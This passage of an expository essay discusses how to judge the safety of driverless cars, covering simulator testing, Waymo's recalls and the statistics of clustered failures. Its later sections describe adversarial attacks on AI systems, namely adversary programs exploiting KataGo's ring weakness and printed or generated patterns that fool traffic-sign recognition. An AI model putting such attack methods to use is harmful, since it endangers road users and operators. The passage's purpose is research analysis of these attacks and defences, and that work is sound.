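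For agents trained by reinforcement learning, Fujimoto and colleagues suggest running the same agent twice from the same random seed and introducing a change halfway through one of the runs. In a deterministic simulator, the two runs are identical until the change, so any later difference measures its effect. They tried this by altering images in Atari games and by swapping members of a team of agents. The method should also work with simulated robots, but it can't be used on a real street, where conditions can't be repeated exactly.

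### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A car that fails in strange surroundings would be less dangerous if it could detect that they were strange and stop. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not score detection separately, but the failures they describe are discouraging. When a blocked road or a group of pedestrians in the lane required caution, the models usually kept following the lane. TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive at full speed. SimLingo often described a nonexistent car or cyclist and followed it, and it hit pedestrians in 87% of these cases. When a wall had a photograph of a road printed on it, every model's score fell from nearly perfect to zero.

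SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 slowed down by about 10% on routes with harmless oddities, such as roadworks in another lane. So they were somewhat sensitive to unfamiliar scenes, but this did not reliably make them drive cautiously when they needed to.

Separate software could compare each scene with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much, but many of its alarms could be false. If one scene in 10,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, a detector that catches 99% of these but also reacts to 1% of ordinary scenes would raise 99 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones in a million scenes. A car that stopped for all of them would block traffic constantly, and making the detector less sensitive would cause it to miss more of the real dangers. Huang and colleagues' system instead checks whether the car is following its planned path and speed, and switches controllers if it keeps drifting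 away from them. That can catch a car that is failing to carry out its plan, but a car driving accurately towards a painted wall would pass the check.

### From a list of failures to a rate

Fail2Drive's 22.8% drop cannot be turned into a crash rate, because nobody knows how often a real car will meet hay bales or a painted wall. The same is true of any list of failures from a search, because the weighted average needs each condition's share of real driving as well as its failure rate. The way testers write their list can also distort the result. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios of which only four were distinct, because the other 48 differed from them only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

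Importance sampling does produce a failure rate, provided that *p*(*x*) is right. In the cut-in example, suppose drivers actually cut in once in 10,000 runs, not once in 100,000 as the tester assumed. The car's true crash probability is then one in 100,000, ten times the tester's estimate, and more simulation would not reveal the error. Finding it would require data on how often drivers cut in. Data on how often events occur are plentiful for lane changes but scarce for floods.

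Searching isn't always the best way to find faults. Zhao and colleagues compare it with random driving in their 2025 paper. Suppose testers divide driving into 100 kinds of situation and run 100 tests of each, and the car has a fault that appears in 1% of the tests of one kind.

| Share of real driving in which the fault can appear | Relevant tests in 10,000 random ones | Chance that random tests find it | Chance that equal testing finds it |
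|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

Testing all situations equally is much better at finding the rare fault but worse at finding the common one, which causes a hundred times as many failures on the road. A team that fixes many rare failures may therefore improve safety very little. This is a good reason to keep driving real miles, but a weak argument against also searching for failures. A good search would in any case concentrate tests on situations where failures have already been found, instead of dividing them equally.

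Repairing the failures a search finds may help less than hoped. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *LaWanle* that driving models often failed turns because of small errors in the car's direction inside the junction. They introduced such errors and trained their own model to recover from them. The model then recovered in 23 of 27 test cases, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data. But when it drove by itself, it completed no more turns than that version on any of three simulators. Earlier training on situations the model had reached by itself had worked much better, helping to raise its success from 19% to 76% on the simulator used for training and from 11% to 56% on another.

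### How accurate are the simulators?

Testing in a simulator cannot reveal failures that depend on conditions the simulator leaves out. Feng and colleagues mention a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment and digital information. Their tests varied road geometry and moving vehicles. They say the method could include weather and other conditions if somebody collected the data, but the tests they ran could not have revealed a problem with roadworks or a power cut, however hostile the simulated traffic was.

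A simulator that carries out commands perfectly can misrepresent even a familiar machine such as a car. In *DrivingBench*, a model that asked for the maximum steering angle typically got about 130 degrees of steering-wheel rotation instead of the intended 180. Another model requested a speed of 1 metre per second, and the car briefly reached 2.8.

The scoring can also be wrong. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. The benchmark's default controller could also replace a model's steering with an angle pointing towards the next target on the route, so a model might pass or fail because of steering it did not produce. Fail2Drive follows Bench2Drive's evaluation protocol, except that it leaves out the comfort score.

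The obvious way to check a simulator is to compare failures in it with failures on the road. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the gap between the two an emerging topic of great importance. Zhao and colleagues propose a test for this gap and illustrate it with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones, or 2.25%. The test requires 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, and these results give only about 83%. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and passes the test.

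Comparing failure rates in the simulator and on the road is practical for near misses but not for serious crashes, because 500 real situations would almost certainly include no serious crashes. A simulator that also produced none would appear to agree perfectly. The rates can also match when the failures differ, as when a car has trouble with cyclists in the simulator and with parked lorries on the road. A real hazard missing from the simulator can kill people, while a simulated failure that would never happen on the road only wastes some of the engineers' time. Because a car can fail in simulation in ways it never would on the road, I doubt the argument of Gerstenecker and colleagues that doing well in CARLA is necessary for doing well on the road.

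 A model trained on real camera images could fail on CARLA's artificial ones and still drive well in a real city.

Developers have responded by rebuilding scenes in simulators from recordings of real drives. The software can then steer away from the recorded path, and the simulator produces the camera images it would have received from its new position. Gao and colleagues took 269 turns from three such simulators. The six released models they tested completed 36% of the turns on average, while replays of the recorded human drives completed 88% to 100%, depending on the simulator. Four of those models had planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully on a popular benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded positions, so the software never faces the results of its own mistakes.

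These rebuilt scenes exposed a serious weakness that the easier test had missed, but its measured severity varied widely between the three simulators. One model, WA-JEPA, completed 68% of turns on one simulator and 9% on another. Models generally did best on the simulator that their developers had used for training or for reporting results, averaging 64% there and 36% on the other two. The turns differ between simulators, which may explain part of the gap, but at least some of these figures must be poor predictions of how the models would turn on a real street. On one simulator, even the replayed human drives left the road in 11% of turns, so unless those drivers actually cut the corner, the simulator has the edge of the road in the wrong place.

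Rebuilding also works only for streets that someone has already filmed from a car. If the street was dry at the time, testers who want to simulate a flood must add the water and guess how it would look to the car's sensors.

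## Whether a low crash rate shows sound behaviour in new conditions

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars mishandled school buses, floods, a power cut and freeway roadworks. By the company's figures up to June 2026, its injury-crash rate was still 82% below the human benchmark. Companies must explain each recall in a filing to NHTSA, so outsiders can follow most of these episodes from the first known failure to the attempted repair.

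### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars often stopped, but some then drove on before the bus had finished loading or unloading. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had features to keep a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that change, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and move it on to clear the path.

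This largely answers Koopman's question about whether the fault was old or new. If Waymo is right, the fault was new, and the cars' first 100 million miles, completed by July 2025 according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), could not have revealed it. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six passings in Atlanta since May. If the first did happen in May, either it had another cause or the fault was older than Waymo thought.

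On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first case that the company attributes to the fault. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. The company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations but no collisions connected with the fault.

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the correction. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about 19 cases that the Austin school district had documented by 24 November. The district told NHTSA that five cases came in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. That cannot explain the 20th case, which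 happened after the repair according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, or the later cases that brought Austin's total to 23 by 23 January 2026 (Education Week, 2026).

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

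The 23 passings therefore include at least two kinds of failure. The November update may have fixed the premature restarts, but it could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person. Both kinds endanger a child crossing the road, so it is reasonable to judge the whole service by the total. But an engineer needs separate counts to tell whether the update worked.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had been adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency acted because most of the violations came after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The published counts do not show this, since 19 of Austin's first 23 cases had happened by 24 November 2025. NHTSA must either know of many later cases or be counting a narrower group. Waymo says it has received no citations since March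 2026, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when the cars would have met few school buses.

The number of times the cars met a stopped school bus is missing. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state this number for every car. At about 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove some 18 million miles in the nine weeks that produced the 12 citations. Two invented encounter rates show how much the failure rate depends on the missing number. If the cars met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, they had 1,800 encounters and one citation for every 150, compared with one for every 15 if they met a bus once every 100,000 miles. The true failure rate is higher than the citations show, because police can only cite a car if somebody sees or films the offence.

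### Floods and a power cut

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. A system that warns of unfamiliar conditions would not have been enough, because the software had already detected the danger and responded too weakly.

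Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after this one event because they all had the same weakness. It had no software fix ready, so it narrowed the operating domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. These restrictions were not enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Excluding floods from the operating domain only works if the company knows which roads are flooded before its cars reach them.

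Waymo's cars failed in the opposite way during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when they made 1,593 long stops. Stopping is usually cautious for one confused car, but when many cars stop during the same emergency, they can block the streets that fire engines and ambulances need. A crash rate does not measure that harm, and neither would a test of one car at one dark traffic light.

### Freeway roadworks

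Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo says the software either failed to recognise a construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

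Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents. Between 16 and 29 June it updated all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway trips. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

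The remedy did not prevent further entries. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Waymo made a change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to federal recall documents quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

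| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Reviewed it together with the April entries below |
| 19 April | 5 | Restricted freeway driving until it could respond better to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Tried to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide |

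The October and November figures come from the recall documents summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The eight entries presumably include the three near Burlingame. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the autumn entries.

On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into places where people were working. They had also done this in May, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's explanation that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

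Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the second recall followed a collision, which happened after a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had corrected that fault by 6 November. For closed lanes, its only remedy as of 30 November was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV's ban was still in place at the end of November, because the DMV will lift it only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

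### Why seven entries are not seven observations

Of the table's 24 entries, 18 fall on four days (counting the three near Burlingame among the eight). Independent failures would almost never cluster like this. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, about one every three days. If failures occurred independently at that rate, a day with seven or more would occur about once in 12 million days.

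This probably happened because cars with the same software met the same closure, or closures laid out in the same way. When one car makes a mistake there, the next is likely to repeat it. As with the stops in the power cut, an interval calculated as if each entry were independent would be much too narrow.

A simple correction treats each cluster as the independent event. If the clusters contain *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ … failures, the relative standard error of the total is about

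√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + …).

For *n* separate failures this is 1/√*n*, as usual. The clustered record is therefore about as informative as

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + …)² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

independent failures. For the seven entries of 18 May alone, this gives 49/49, or one. For the 13 spring entries it gives 169/75, or a little over two.

If the seven failures were independent, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from 2.8 to 14.4. If they were a single cluster, the interval is seven times the one for a single event, or 0.2 to 39. The May entries would therefore have been of little use for predicting the number of failures in another six weeks of the same driving.

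Even this correction may be insufficient, because it assumes that the clusters are independent. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so one fault can produce clusters on many dates, and one update can remove them all or introduce a new kind. A single release introduced the school-bus fault.

The seven entries do provide more information about what happens once a car reaches the closure. But Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of cars that reached it and stayed out, so the failure rate there is unknown. The software failed almost every time if eight cars reached the closure, but only once in a hundred times if 700 did.

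The same caution applies to periods without failures. The recall documents count the autumn entries from 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. If there were no entries during those 14 weeks, the June remedy would have looked successful, but the cars might simply have met few of the kind of closure that confused them.

### What a crash count records

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations and recalled 950 cars.

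Cruise had announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. A count of injury crashes records the whole event as one crash, which a human driver set off. If the Cruise car had hit the pedestrian and then stayed where it was, the total would have been the same, so the count does not capture the car's dangerous decision to move after the impact.

Two Waymo incidents show how a crash count can misrepresent how well a car drives. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (Shepardson, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Federal investigators have yet to decide whether the car should have been going more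 slowly. The incident counts as an injury crash, though the car may have done better than many drivers would have. In Austin, according to the school district, a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, but this is not included in the crash count.

### Two readings of the record

Waymo's supporters can point out that these episodes caused very little injury. The company reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn freeway entries, and the car in the San Antonio flood was empty. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that service meanwhile spread to 15 metropolitan areas, and the estimated reduction in injury crashes hardly changed. Waymo calls the November recalls standard steps in refining its technology. Human drivers make similar mistakes, and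 five of them passed the same school bus in Austin on one morning. Waymo can correct a fault in every car within weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

The figures for harm support this reading. Suppose none of the 24 freeway entries injured anyone. If the entries were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an injury per entry would be about 12%. Because they were clustered, they are equivalent to only about six independent entries, which raises the bound to 39%. Even at that rate, 24 entries would cause about nine injury crashes on average, compared with the 841 that Waymo calculates its cars have avoided.

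Critics answer that the crash rate did not reveal a danger that a regulator considered serious enough to end a service immediately. Those at risk were road workers on foot beside moving traffic. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that their associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, who normally rely on eye contact with drivers. Luck may partly explain the absence of injuries, and repeated repairs had not stopped the entries. Waymo had also tested its school-bus correction before release and reported success, so neither the earlier mileage nor the company's own tests showed how the cars would behave.

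The critics have the better argument about freeways, because the human benchmark behind the 82% reduction excludes freeway driving. The comparison therefore does not measure how safely Waymo drives there. The 841 avoided crashes do not justify accepting the entries either, because California could stop the freeway trips and leave the city service running. To show that the ban makes people less safe, Waymo would need to compare its freeway crashes with those of human drivers on the same freeways, including any harm to road workers.

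People inside and outside the cars suffered fewer injuries, so the record does not support the stronger criticism that these failures make the city crash rate meaningless. But the cars can fail very often in a rare condition without changing that rate much.

### Counting failures in each condition

Reporting how often the cars met each condition, and how often they failed in it, would settle most of this dispute. For roadworks, Waymo could report how many closures its cars approached, how many they entered, how fast they were going and whether workers were present. If cars approached 3,000 separate closures without entering one, the rule of three would put the entry rate below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. As with crash rates, the count would have to start again after a major software update.

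A human benchmark for each condition would be just as important. Austin's bus cameras film human drivers as well as robotaxis, so researchers could sample stops and compare the share of each group that drove past an extended stop arm. This would replace Koopman's rough estimate that Waymo's cars broke the rule ten times as often as people, and test Waymo's claim that its updated software does better than human drivers. Cameras at roadworks could provide the same comparison for closed lanes. The case for singling out Waymo would be much weaker if human drivers entered as often per closure under similar conditions, but the lack of injuries so far would be poor reassurance if they entered a tenth as often.

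Regulators do not yet collect these numbers routinely. NHTSA asked for data on school-bus encounters only after it had opened an investigation. Under California's new rules, if a driverless car drove smoothly through a line of cones and out the other side, the company's reports would probably record only the mileage.

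## The view that an opponent makes the average rate the wrong measure

Floods, power cuts and roadworks happen regardless of how well a robotaxi copes with them. Security researchers study attackers who choose conditions to make a system fail, and they argue that a failure rate averaged over ordinary use is a poor guide to what those attackers can achieve.

An opponent who can always put a road closure in front of the invented car from the first section faces one that fails 1,000 times per million miles, about 500 times its field rate. If the opponent can close only a share *s* of the car's route, the rate is

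1 + 999*s* failures per million miles,

which gives 11 per million when *s* is 1% and 101 when it is 10%. Past mileage cannot supply *s*, because it depends on the opponent's money and motives.

Treating an attack as one more distribution shift can hide the fact that opponents choose when and how to attack. In some of their tests, Fujimoto and colleagues picked random moments to alter the images a game-playing agent saw. That is a fair model of a faulty sensor, but an opponent would wait for a moment when one wrong move would do serious damage. Opponents also choose which alteration to make. Suppose there are 1,000 small ways to alter a stop sign and the software misreads one of them. A random alteration fools it 0.1% of the time, but an opponent who has found the right one fools it every time.

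Some researchers who measure ordinary reliability also distrust averages. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing code. They keep safety violations out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their measures cover natural variation and accidental faults but not attacks. That scope is reasonable, but an operator with only these measures would not know whether somebody could cause the catastrophes at will.

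### Worst-case failure for a given opponent

A worst case with no limit on the opponent is useless, since anybody with enough explosive can stop a car. Security researchers therefore state what the opponent can spend and what the opponent knows. The worst-case failure rate is then

*W*(*B*, *K*) = the highest failure rate *r* among all the conditions that an opponent with budget *B* and knowledge *K* can create.

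The budget may be money, time, computing power or the amount by which the opponent can alter an image. Knowledge falls into three rough grades. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a gray-box attacker can run a copy and see its outputs but not its inner workings, and a black-box attacker can only watch how the system behaves. A larger budget or more knowledge can only lengthen the list of conditions, so it cannot lower *W*.

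*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the idea for classifiers. It defines, for each input *x*, a set *U*(*x*) of altered versions that the attacker may substitute, and it assumes that the attacker knows the classifier. The classifier fails at *x* if it mislabels any version in that set. A worst-case error rate is the share of ordinary inputs where the classifier fails, so it still averages over the inputs and takes the worst case only over the alterations. The paper treats natural distribution shift as a separate problem.

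The result depends on which alterations count. If vandals paint a stop sign grey, for example, people can't read it either. One of Balcan and colleagues' definitions covers only alterations that leave the correct label unchanged, which would exclude the grey sign. Comparing the robotaxi with human drivers would serve the same purpose, because an attack that fools people just as often doesn't show a weakness specific to the robotaxi.

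Balcan and colleagues also describe a learner that can guarantee that a prediction is right unless somebody has altered the input by more than a stated amount. The guarantee assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers. They show that it can cover many inputs in simple cases, such as two classes with a straight boundary between them, but video from a car is much more complex.

### Effort instead of miles

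Miles are a bad unit of exposure for attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker spends before succeeding, much as engineers measure reliability by time to failure. Their measure of effort covers money, time, skill and experience, including practice on a different copy of the system. It also covers bribing an employee, which they would measure by the size of the bribe, since the time it takes hardly matters.

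If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, their security function is

*R*(*e*) = *P*(*E* > *e*),

the probability that the system withstands an effort of *e*. In the simplest case every unit of effort has the same small chance of succeeding. Suppose a breach then takes 100 days of expert work on average. The system has an e^(−0.5), or 61%, chance of withstanding 50 days of work and a 5% chance of withstanding 300. The rule of three carries over too. Testers who attack for 300 days and get nowhere can say with 95% confidence that a breach takes at least 100 days on average.

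Littlewood and colleagues doubted that an attacker's daily chance of success stays constant. Attackers presumably try their most promising ideas first, so their chance falls as these run out. Learning from failed attempts raises it. The two effects might cancel, but nobody had the data to check. If learning dominates, 300 days without a success are much weaker evidence than the rule of three implies, because the testers may have been about to succeed.

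They also noticed that some weaknesses, once found, allow many further breaches with little extra effort. In a fleet with shared software, the first failure might take a year of work, and the next thousand might take an afternoon. Their measure therefore counts the effort up to the first breach through each weakness.

If several attackers are independent and alike, and succeed purely at random, a thousand people who each spend an hour are as dangerous as one team that spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues called this assumption very naive. A thousand passers-by, the kind of attacker robotaxis mainly face, would mostly try the same few things. A team, which is what military drones face, could build on what it learned.

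The 1993 paper concluded that a theory that could give numbers for particular systems was still far off, and suggested experiments with "tame" attackers. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, including Littlewood, reported a pilot experiment in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993). The group's later chapter, *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995), describes two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* explains that progress was hard partly because effort has to reflect an attacker's education, skill and experience, so an hour of a beginner's work is not the same amount of effort as an hour of a specialist's. The difficulty largely disappears when the attacker is a program, because researchers can then measure effort in computing time.

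### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it had learned by playing against itself, so any easily found weakness should already have made it lose games in training.

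The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It had gray-box access and could only make legal moves. Their first adversary caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). Training it took 20.4 GPU days (days of work by one data-centre processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

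Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They next trained a new adversary against the defended program, and it found a different weakness that those games had not revealed. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo playing without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

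More search helped KataGo, but the undefended version still lost 72% of 50 games (95% interval about 58% to 84%) when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Its win estimates also provided no useful warning. They were above 99% for most of a typical losing game, and KataGo often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, yet it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Those years of ordinary play had given no sign that such a weak player could beat KataGo almost every time.

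Finding the cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Repeating it took almost no compute. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Littlewood and colleagues had described this pattern, in which the first breach takes a lot of effort and later ones take little.

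The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not been trained against. People using the same idea did much better and beat several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. Keeping software secret may therefore protect it less than its owner hopes if attackers can practise on a similar system.

### A defence has to face attackers who know it

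KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions like those in the cyclic attack. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days against the improved KataGo. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move, with a slightly different form of the same attack.

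Testing a defence against old attacks can show only that its designers have dealt with those attacks. In an adaptive evaluation, the attackers know about the defence and may change their methods to get around it. The reason is similar to that for keeping a driving benchmark out of training, but here a fixed set of test cases is not enough because the attackers must keep inventing new ones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried this on three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's training on cyclic positions, which by then had more than doubled. The second was nine rounds of training, in each of which an adversary learned a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The third was a new Go program they built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. The table also includes the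 undefended program for comparison and one result from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the same project's account for general readers.

| Program attacked | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | New attack that tempts it to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
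| Same | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2024 | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same | Cyclic attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

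All of the defences failed, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The variations look much alike to people, and even novices can easily learn to defend against them. The program that had been through nine rounds beat all of the earlier adversaries but lost to new ones.

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's computing to win 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but it won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. An evaluator who had tried only this attacker would have reported that searching 4,096 positions nearly solved the problem. The attacker from the last round, which had trained for longer, won 42% of games even when the defender searched sixteen times that many. A staged attack can therefore prove that a system is weak, but when it fails, a better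 attacker may still succeed.

Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping a known attack takes relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. They think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find ways to produce varied attacks with less computing. They also suggest letting the defender keep changing while attackers study it. All the adversaries in these experiments trained against a fixed copy, with no limit on the number of games. Nobody outside Waymo has a copy of its software to practise on, and the company can update every car within weeks. Go is easier to defend in other ways, though, because the attacker can only place a stone or pass.

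### Traffic signs in the laboratory and on the road

Much of the research on attacking driverless cars concerns traffic signs. Researchers design a pattern that makes sign-recognition software miss a real sign or detect one that isn't there, then print it and photograph the result. In a typical physical test, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) photographed altered signs printed on A4 paper from several distances and angles, and found that the attack succeeded less often from further away. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide and many speed-limit signs are about 60, so a sheet 5 metres from the camera looks as large as a real sign at about 14 metres. Tests like this show that the pattern still works after printing, but not that a moving car would misread it.

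*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions but did not transfer to other systems, and overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

The likely explanation is that commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it, even if they miss it in later images. Suppose a car takes 60 images on its approach and an attack has a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each one. If the images were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Real images resemble one another, so the true chance would be higher, but the success rate per image still overstates the danger to a car that keeps signs in memory.

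For attacks that create false signs, memory could have the opposite effect. If one sighting is enough for the software to register a sign, a pattern that fools it in only 5% of images would succeed about 95% of the time under the same assumptions. Later results in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this. The researchers used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that the software recognizes as a particular sign. The patterns fooled the systems in cars from two leading brands 97% of the time. In a separate test of a whole driving system, the patterns caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older attacks tested for comparison never did.

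The 2024 result is a good reason to doubt laboratory success rates, but the low overall rate is an average that includes attacks that worked every time against certain functions. An attacker who knows which attack defeats which function, and who meets the right model of car, can expect to succeed. The tests therefore support a high estimate of the danger from somebody with a particular target, and a low one for a random prankster, who cannot choose the car and so has much worse odds.

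These were driver-assistance functions in ordinary cars. A robotaxi may be able to check a sign against its map and other sensors, so neither the 2024 results nor the later 97% figure should be applied to Waymo. None of the recalls and investigations described above involved a doctored sign. This suggests that such attacks are rare, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone tried one.

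### Machines that read instructions

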